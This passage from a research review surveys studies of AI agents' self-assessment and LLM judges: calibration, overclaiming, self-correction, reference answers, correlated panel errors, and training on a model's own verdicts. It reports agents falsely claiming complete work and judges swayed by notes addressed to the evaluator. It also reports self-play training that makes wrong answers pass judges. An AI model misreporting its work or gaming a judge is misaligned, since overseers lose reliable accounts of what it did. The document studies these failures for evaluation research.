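Doubt during the work was no more informative. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was too low. Its confidence fell on 97% of the tasks, and slightly more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped good attempts along with bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on.

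### Asking for bugs

In one task, search results on Open Library, an online book catalogue, omitted a particular identifier. The patch added the identifier to the fields that the program fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer noted that this matched the treatment of similar identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced the data further and found that the function assembling the final result did not include the new field, so the program would fetch the identifier and then drop it. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of being correct, and the patch failed.

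Looking for bugs improved calibration for every model compared with the ordinary review. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But 45% of the estimates for failed patches were still at 70% or above, down from 72% with the ordinary review. Looking for bugs also raised the cost from 23 to 52 cents a task.

Lowering an overconfident model's estimates improves calibration even if the reviewer has found no bugs. To test whether the reviews also helped distinguish good patches from bad ones, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on each. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the search for bugs added no information. *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to the observed success rate, reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01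 without a second review. However, it needs labelled outcomes and, like other rescaling, leaves the AUROC unchanged at 0.58.

The other two models may have found real faults in their search. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 on bad patches and 8 on good ones. With so few successful patches, neither difference was statistically significant.

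*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about recalibration. Recalibration corrected the scale of the confidence scores, but the scores of passing and failing programs still overlapped, and the corrected scores added little to the overall pass rate.

### When an agent announces success

Many agents report that a task is done without giving a probability. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on review tasks that required them to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention that the review was incomplete.

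*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. The state of a database shows whether the agent completed each task. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures. Reasoning before answering did not prevent these claims. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate on a second benchmark, 79%, and its written reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of checking it.

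The feedback an agent gets while working may explain part of this. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent wrote code to operate business software. A wrong field name immediately caused an error message, but a poor business decision or a violation of company policy did not. The agent almost always reported success. The paper suggests that training on code, which rewards passing tests and running without errors, may lead models to treat a task as complete once the code runs.

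Newer models are not consistently better at judging their own work. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to predict their scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points on average, and their predictions barely correlated with their results. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for a run that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated, typically by more than 10 points. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both recognized that their work had gone badly but still predicted about 70%, when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

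Models can still estimate their performance more accurately after a task than before it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents that act in an environment and had them estimate their task completion at the start and again at the end. All eight were more accurate at the end, though they still generally overestimated. This is consistent with the coding results, where Gemini's overestimate also shrank after the work, by 22 points, but its AUROC stayed near chance.

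Running the agent again is not a reliable check either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each task and found cases where an agent submitted the same wrong patch every time.

### Errors in the model's own reply

In early work on self-review, researchers asked models to find and correct their own mistakes. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and often became less accurate when they tried. Later experiments tested whether models cannot recognise such errors, or can recognise them but fail to act on them in their own text.

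*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how often models correct a mistake in their own reply with how often they correct the same mistake in a user's message. In one version of a test item, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model must continue a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. Tsui recorded how often the model ended with the correct answer. If it does so only when the mistake is in the user's message, it has the knowledge to correct the mistake but does not use that knowledge on its own text.

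The *blind spot* is the share of this ability that disappears when the mistake is in the model's reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the reply) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message).

Tsui tested 14 open models that do not produce long reasoning before answering. Their average accuracies were:

| Test items | Number | Mistake in the model's reply | Mistake in the user's message |
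|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 286 | 49.9% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics with inserted mistakes | 1,313 | 18.3% | 88.1% |
| Mathematics with mistakes from real model solutions | 448 | 20.0% | 62.0% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui attributes it to training data, since common instruction-training collections contain almost no examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that contain such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Without any training, adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% across the 14 models. Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none.

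These figures are for errors that Tsui inserted. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, so in practice, presenting a model's errors as the user's would lead it to correct far fewer of them than the 64.5% suggests.

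### Moving a claim to another speaker

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether the difference is due to the role label that chat systems put on each message, such as user, assistant or tool. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's recorded reasoning and kept only the tasks in which the agent carried on without correcting it. They then told the agent to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a message from the user, as the output of a calculator or as an entry in the system's memory.

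A correction counted only if the agent explicitly identified the claim as wrong. With the audit instruction alone, Qwen2.5-72B corrected the claim on 16.7% of the mathematics tasks and Llama-3.3-70B on none. When the claim also appeared as a memory entry, the rates were 70.0% and 86.7%, respectively. At least one of the new labels gave a statistically significant improvement in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each. The other two combinations already had high rates under the audit instruction alone.

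Repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning raised its rate by only 6.7 points, which was not significant. Warning Qwen that its earlier thoughts or arithmetic might be wrong lowered the rate to 3.3% or zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can check the claim but does not treat part of its own reasoning as a separate statement that it can reject.

The memory label led the models to correct errors openly more often, but it did not significantly improve their final answers. With the audit instruction alone, Qwen already gave the correct final answer in 76.7% of trials, because it often recalculated the result without mentioning the mistake. With the memory label, it was correct in 80.0%. Llama's rate of correct final answers fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. An open correction is still useful if a person or another program reads the reasoning. But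 Chen and colleagues knew which claim was wrong, and a deployed system would have to find it first. Their rates also cover only false claims, so they do not measure how often a model would reject a true claim presented in the same way.

A simpler way to change the speaker is to start a new conversation and paste in the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this on the hypothesis that it removes the trigger for the blind spot, though the paper did not measure this directly. Reviewers can still be overconfident when the work is presented as someone else's. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, separate agents received each patch as another agent's work and still overestimated it. In a smaller comparison of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Since Gemini rated its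 own patches lower, favouring one's own work can't explain the overconfidence.

### Search results and program output

The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a version of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that answered directly to versions that could search for documents or run code. To separate confidence from accuracy, they looked only at questions that the model got wrong in every setting.

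On these questions, a version trained to search had higher average confidence than the model without search (94.8% versus 87.9% on one test and 96.7% versus 85.9% on another). On a set of competition mathematics problems, a version trained to run code had lower confidence than the model without code (86.8% versus 96.8%), but its confidence was still far too high, since it solved only 18.2% of the problems. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the effects differ because a search nearly always returns something related to the question, which the model wrongly treats as support, while faulty code often produces an error message.

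### Training agents to predict failure

Training partly causes this overconfidence, and different training can reduce it. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using a reward for both correct answers and accurate confidence. An early version gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier score. Under this rule, an answer with 0% confidence earned zero whether it was right or wrong. On one test, the 3-billion-parameter model became well calibrated, but its accuracy was only 22.3%, compared with 43.1% under ordinary training. A revised rule gave every correct answer a higher reward than any wrong one. On questions outside the training sets, it reduced the same model's calibration error from 0.610 to 0.192 and raised AUROC from 0.702 to 0.763, with no loss of accuracy.

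Steps in longer tasks often have no single correct action, because many actions can lead to success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) therefore scored the agent's stated confidence at every step against the eventual outcome. The basic reward is 1 minus the Brier score. At any step of an attempt that later fails, stating 80% earns 0.36 and stating 20% earns 0.96. The training method already runs several attempts at each task, so their outcomes can serve as labels without extra runs.

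Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded attempts in three simulated environments, which raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Much of this gain could come from the length of the attempt. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79–0.86 and beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) found the same problem in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Failed attempts there tend to run longer, so one divided by the total number of steps, which is known only after the attempt ends, predicted success with an AUROC of at least 0.957.

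Confidence can thus appear to predict success because the task is easy, the attempt is near its end, or this particular attempt is going well. To separate these explanations, Hathidara trained the model while it acted in ALFWorld and looked at the first three steps. Four versions of the reward raised AUROC on those steps from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Across all steps, calibration error fell from 0.419 to 0.115 or less, but much of that came from the model learning that success was rare and lowering its average stated confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

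Training improved recognition of which tasks the agent would fail. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC in the first three steps was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it, with no significant gain for any version of the reward. Few tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so a modest gain could have gone undetected. The signal can help a team decide which tasks to give the agent, but it is little help in choosing between two finished attempts at the same task.

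Results were more encouraging on TextWorld, a set of text-based games. AUROC among attempts at the same game rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

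## Judges that see only the question and the answer

Agents are poor at telling their good attempts at a task from their bad ones, so many teams have a second model check the work. The cheapest arrangement to run is a blind judge, whose prompt contains only the question, the answer and an instruction to assess the answer, sometimes with a list of qualities to look for. The judge returns a verdict of correct or incorrect, a rating or a probability. In *pairwise* judging, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some judges favour an answer because of its position, so experimenters often run each pair in both orders.

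A judge that sees only the question and the answer can rely only on that text and what it learned in training. The text alone can be enough to detect a contradiction, an arithmetic error or an ignored part of the question. The judge can detect a fluent, consistent falsehood only if it has learned the relevant facts or can work them out. In the second-floor case, the reply that the passages did not settle the cost was false, but it would have read exactly the same if it had been true. More generally, Kumar and colleagues note that if two situations call for different verdicts but give the judge the same input, any verdict it returns is wrong in one of them.

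Asking the same judge again is a weak safeguard, because it can repeat the same wrong verdict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges from nine providers. Two judges in commercial use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but were also severely biased towards one position when comparing a pair of answers. Raw agreement rates overstated the performance of all the judges. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

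The judge's beliefs can also cause false alarms. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with invented ones. The judge flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark down anything different, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

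### Questions the judge cannot answer

If a judge compares each answer with the one it would give, its verdicts should be reliable only on questions it can answer correctly. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) tested this with BFF-Bench, 160 questions that finance professionals wrote from scratch. Each question and its reference answer took about an hour to write and check.

In one example, a model must show how a telephone lease affects a business's accounts for 2023. The two-year lease starts on 1 April 2023, and the business pays 3,000 dollars at the start and 9,000 dollars each at the end of March 2024 and March 2025. The payments total 21,000 dollars, or 10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is 7,875 dollars, of which 4,875 is still to be paid. A response that recorded only the 3,000 dollars paid as the expense would be wrong but could still read well.

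Six models answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, producing 1,200 responses. Three annotators graded each response and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also graded the answers to them. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. Since these models had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could compare each judge's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with those on questions it had got wrong. The table gives the kappa between judge and experts when the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair. The first figure in each cell is for questions the judge had answered correctly, and the second is for those it had got wrong.

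| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

Without an expert's answer, every judge did much worse on the questions it could not answer. With no reference, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.78 on questions it could answer to 0.30 on those it could not. With its own answer as the reference, kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16. A judge's own answer helps when it is right, but a wrong answer probably leads the judge to favour responses that share the mistake. This is a risk for any method that makes the judge solve the question first.

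With the expert references, GPT-4o still reached a kappa of 0.83 on the questions it had failed, which suggests that the fall isn't only due to hard questions being hard to grade. The mix of right and wrong responses can change kappa by itself, but it can't explain the fall either, because every pair had one of each. When GPT-4o judged single responses without a reference, its kappa fell from 0.46 to 0.16.

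A correct reference can help a judge even if no expert wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answers and 0.69 with the experts' own. Deliberately falsified references lowered it to 0.21. References written by models can also contain unintended errors. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

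### Judges from 2026

All five of those judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more questions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested recent judges on JudgeBench, where one response in each of 350 pairs is correct, so guessing would score 50%. Without a reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the correct response 94.7% of the time when it could reason at length first. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% with reasoning and 84.4% without it, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. Reasoning raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 65.6% to 84.0%, which is consistent with the idea that a judge without a reference does well when it can work out the answer itself.

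Some questions have answers that no judge could know or work out from the prompt. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, and computed the answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems, all built on the open model Qwen3-14B, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three judges graded these answers under three conditions. They saw the question and answer either alone, with the material the system had retrieved (up to eight passages, plus any database queries and their results), or with the computed answer.

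| Judge | Evidence besides question and answer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 88.9% | 30.7% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 91.1% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computed answer | 99.9% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 54.3% | 41.1% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 69.9% | 40.9% | 0.29 |
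| Qwen3-14B | Computed answer | 89.7% | 16.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 42.0% | 22.4% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 74.4% | 44.5% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | Computed answer | 83.0% | 7.3% | 0.76 |

When Opus was given the computed answer, it agreed with the ground truth almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.982). When it saw only the question and the answer being judged, kappa fell to 0.557, and adding eight retrieved passages raised it only to 0.576. Evidence helps a judge only if it settles the question, and eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. Even for questions about a single paper, Opus accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers without the passages and 30.0% with them. Such errors can be hard to spot because a paper may report efficiencies for several devices, and a figure for the wrong device looks plausible.

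The total score hid most of these mistakes. The blind Opus judge passed 23.0% of the answers, close to the 20.4% that were correct, because its false alarms and false acceptances nearly cancelled out. Its estimates for individual systems were less accurate. One system, which could query the database directly, was 52.6% accurate, but Opus put its accuracy at 66.4%. Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for systems that retrieved text. When Opus also saw the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0% of the system's wrong answers, because it could then detect faults such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median.

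The blind Qwen3-14B judge ranked a system that answered from memory as the best of the six, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were correct. The judge accepted 67.9% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-14B had also written them, so the same factual errors may have affected both the answers and the judgments.

### Too ready to accept

Several experiments have found that judges without a reference answer accept too many wrong answers. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They checked how well each judge knew the material, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though this is the highest figure reported and may not be typical. The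 changed verdicts generally agreed with human labels on the subset that people had checked.

Ratings on a scale have a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses one at a time and found that the scores varied from run to run and bunched near the top. According to the paper, this happens because most responses seem strong when a judge sees them in isolation.

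*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tested judges on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. At the default threshold, the judges accepted 18% to 55% of the wrong answers. At a stricter threshold, one judge rejected some right answers as well, even though it could answer 67% to 81% of those questions itself. It could answer at least 93% of the questions where it accepted a right answer.

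Strong judges can also be too strict. On the solar-cell questions, Opus accepted 11% of the wrong answers but rejected 31% of the correct ones. Han and colleagues attribute the rejections to Opus being unable to verify the statistics independently. A team therefore cannot assume that a blind judge's pass rate is too high and adjust it downwards.

A judge may be more lenient towards its own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong responses more often when they had written them, especially if they had no reference answer or only their own answer as the reference. A clear reference appears to limit this bias. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) used three recent models to judge answers to human-written puzzles. It measured each judge's bias as a bonus, the accuracy that the judge's scores gave models from its own developer minus the average accuracy that the other two judges gave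 those models. With references pieced together from spoilers, Claude Opus 4.8 gave Anthropic's models a bonus of 1.4 points. With clean references, its bonus was 0.3 points, and the other two judges' bonuses were also below one point.

Because a blind judge relies on the text of the answer, that text can also manipulate it. Subramanian appended a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong response in each pair. The note reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts from the Claude and GPT judges, but 77.3% of those from Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning. *Decision models* are a cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities over fixed options and writes no text. Across 14 of them, the note reversed between zero and 49.0% of correct verdicts.

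### Showing the judge the source

Source material can supply knowledge that the judge lacks, as the passages did in the second-floor case. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had checked against source documents. Giving the judges those documents mattered more than the choice of judge. It helped in all eleven parts of the collection and cut the false-alarm rate on supported claims from 43% to 15%.

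On news summaries, giving the judge the source article reduced false alarms but did not help it catch more errors. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the incorrect ones than before.

The judge needs the source that the answer came from. On answers without errors, it raised 20.9 false complaints per answer when given a different answer's source, 12.4 with no source, and 7.5 with the true source. It found almost as many errors with only the sentences most relevant to the claims, about 11% of the source, as with the whole source. On dialogues and long documents, even the right source raised balanced accuracy by only 0.025 or less.

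Kumar and colleagues all work for a company, Hosho. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set in advance. Their LLM-AggreFact comparison is among their more secure results because it uses the collection's published labels and needs no further interpretation of the judge's comments. In that comparison, the blind judge saw only a claim, without a question. In their tests on instruction following and school mathematics, the blind judge did not even see the task, so those tests are weak evidence about judges that do see the question. The same limitation applies to the finding from those tests that revising answers using a blind judge's feedback can make them worse.

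### One correct answer or many

Teams that lack a source often have a reference, an answer they believe to be correct, which they can give to the judge instead. Whether this helps depends on the task. Kumar and colleagues compared references with sources on two collections. Each question in HaluEval has one correct answer, while a news article in FRANK can have many good summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy.

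| Evidence given to the judge | HaluEval questions | FRANK news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference answer or summary | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source material | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.618 |

On HaluEval, the reference worked better than the source. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognize as correct. But the reference also raised the detection rate slightly, from 85.0% with the source to 88.2%.

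On FRANK, a reference summary alone did not help the judge, and adding one to the article removed the article's benefit, raising the false-alarm rate from 31% to 70%. Two faithful summaries can select different facts. If a correct sentence reports a fact that the reference omits, a judge that relies on the reference will treat the sentence as unsupported, even when the article confirms it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article. They tested only one judge on one collection, so other judges might make better use of the article and reference together.

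In Subramanian's tests of decision models, the effect of a reference answer also varied with the task. With a reference written by GPT-5.6, 11 of the 14 models scored 90.3% to 93.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 69.1% to 84.6% without one. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, the same kind of reference raised the scores of the ten weaker models but lowered those of the four strongest. Jev, one of those four, fell from 81.7% to 75.4%.

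References can also be incomplete even for a single question of fact. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that, across 624 graded answers, judging against references led to 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections, mostly where the list of accepted answers had gaps. On 26 answers that the original labels marked wrong but human annotators considered correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.645 to 0.780. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch may need checking against another source.

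### References that contradict the judge

A judge can also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took questions from four collections and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. They then asked 13 judges whether an answer matched the reference they were given. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judges only had to compare the answer with the reference, so an answer naming John should have passed.

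GPT-4o correctly judged 98.5% of the answers to a set of science questions with the original references, but only 49.8% after Lee and colleagues swapped the references at random. This was no better than chance, because half of the answers matched the reference. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. Believable wrong references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the same set less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. When the reference matched what the judge mistakenly believed, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the judges could do the task but relied on their own knowledge more than on the reference.

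Instructing GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. Models trained to reason lost much less. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

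This matters when a fact changes after the judge's training, because the judge may reject the up-to-date answer. But the effect was smallest for fast-changing facts, perhaps because the judges were less confident about them. Ignoring a reference can also be correct. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify a falsified reference as wrong and grade the response correctly. A judge that always follows the reference will repeat every mistake in it, so someone still has to check the references.

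### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

A team can poll several judges and take a majority vote instead of finding a better judge. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, the vote misses 10.4% of wrong answers, because at least two judges have to miss the same one. If all three miss the same answers, the vote still misses 20%.

The correlation φ measures where a panel lies between these two extremes. It is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. For *k* judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

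*k*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could tell if one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

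All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other three test sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although identifying the best judge requires labelled data. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

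Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli used items on which people often disagree. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. On RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses, the panel was worth 2.0 votes.

Choosing judges from different developers helps only a little in these data. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli also cites a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the larger and more accurate models in that study made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

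Rao and Callison-Burch found that the models they tested in autumn 2026 shared even more of their errors. They compared two decision models with low-cost judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 items that people had rated against written criteria. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the human rating. On most sets with graded scales, Jev and the other judges were harsher than the people, so part of the overlap comes from shared strictness. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

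Shared errors also limit systems that pass only doubtful cases to a second judge. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, sending Jev's least confident verdicts to one of the low-cost judges improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they chose the threshold using the correct labels.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt checked labels for products in online shops and outperformed every individual judge, even though the judges' errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the whole panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a model from another family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

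## Judges that answer the question themselves first

Adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes, and one cause of shared mistakes is that they all read the same text. A judge that sees the *candidate* (the answer being assessed) before working out its own answer tends to rate how plausible the candidate looks. This effect, called *anchoring*, can mislead a judge even on a question it could answer correctly.

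Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 could misjudge answers to an elementary mathematics problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. They tested three prompts on ten mathematics questions, showing the answers in both orders, which gave 20 trials per prompt. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6, but GPT-4 could still see the answers and often repeated their mistakes in its own working. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then giving it that solution as a reference for grading, reduced the number to 3.

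Whether a model answers before seeing a claim also seems to matter outside grading. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, gave a frontier model incorrect claims while restricting its ability to check them. The model adopted the claim in 54.2% of answers when the claim came first, and in 31.6% when it came after the model had committed to its own answer. Liu treats the results as exploratory, and the two prompts differed in length, so order may not explain the whole gap. When the claim came first but the model could check it fully, the model adopted it in only 4.2% of answers.

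*Commit-first judging* uses this order effect to protect the judge:

1. The judge works out its own answer and writes it in a fixed format.
2. That answer can no longer change.
3. The judge or a program compares the candidate with it and accepts the candidate only if the two match.

Suppose the question is how many apples Leo has left if he starts with 20, gives half away, buys 12 and bakes 5 into a pie. A judge that has already committed to 17 has to reject a candidate answer of 11, even if its explanation is convincing.

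### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou ran the most detailed test of this method in the experiment where a small model learned from its own verdicts on school mathematics. The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. Zhou suppressed its reasoning during this step so that it would make many mistakes. The model then judged the answers without reference answers, and training made the accepted ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This is a form of *self-play* because the same model supplies both the answers and the verdicts.

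To track true accuracy, Zhou compared the model's final answers with the correct ones on 1,319 test questions. The correct answers were never shown to the judge or used in training. Zhou calls this check a *hidden anchor*, meaning a fixed point for comparison. The term is unrelated to the anchoring that misleads judges.

Training made wrong answers more convincing, which raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were cleanly laid out and shorter on average than before, but their arithmetic was incorrect. In a control run, Zhou rewarded matches with the correct answer instead of the judge's approval. The pass rate was not similarly inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's verdicts caused the problem rather than the training algorithm.

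Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 0.377 → 0.165 |
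| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% → 55.2% | 0.311 → 0.086 |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did, the strictest possible rule. It still passed 55% of the wrong answers in the run shown, and 65% on average over three runs. The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. It would have passed 47% of the wrong answers if the judges' errors had been independent.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. The same is then true of a panel of such judges, whatever majority it requires. Training that makes wrong answers look more plausible therefore leads any such panel to accept more of them. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose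 from 56% to 85%.

### Recomputing and committing

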